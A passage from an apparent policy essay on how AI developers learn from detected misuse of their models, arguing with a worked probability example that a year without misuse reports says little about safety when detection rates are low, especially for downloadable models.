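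However, developers usually report what they changed but not how well it worked. A new detector might catch most similar attacks, or only those that use the same words. Developers could test the detector on altered versions of old cases and publish the share it catches. They could also measure whether they detect each kind of misuse sooner the second time, but they publish too few dates for outsiders to measure this.

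Developers also learn these lessons after victims have been harmed. Anthropic learned from GTG-2002 after the extortionist had attacked 17 organisations. Gradual release is much harder to defend when a single success could be a catastrophe than when early misuse does limited damage. What one developer learns may also protect only its own models. The Takaichi campaign, for example, went ahead without ChatGPT.

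Developers learn much less when they find nothing. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody is using a certain dangerous capability. Suppose also that if somebody is, there is a 17% chance that the developer will find out within a year, the same as the share of quiet campaigns ever detected in the earlier example. After a year without any sign of misuse, the probability is

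(0.5 × 0.83) / (0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5) ≈ 45%.

A year without reports has hardly changed the investigator's estimate. If the chance of detection were 90%, the same year would reduce the probability of misuse to about 9%. A developer that wants to treat the absence of reports as evidence of safety therefore has to show that it would probably have noticed misuse. For a hosted model, imitation campaigns could provide some of that evidence. For a downloaded model, the developer has almost no chance of noticing misuse, so the absence of reports is almost no evidence of safety.
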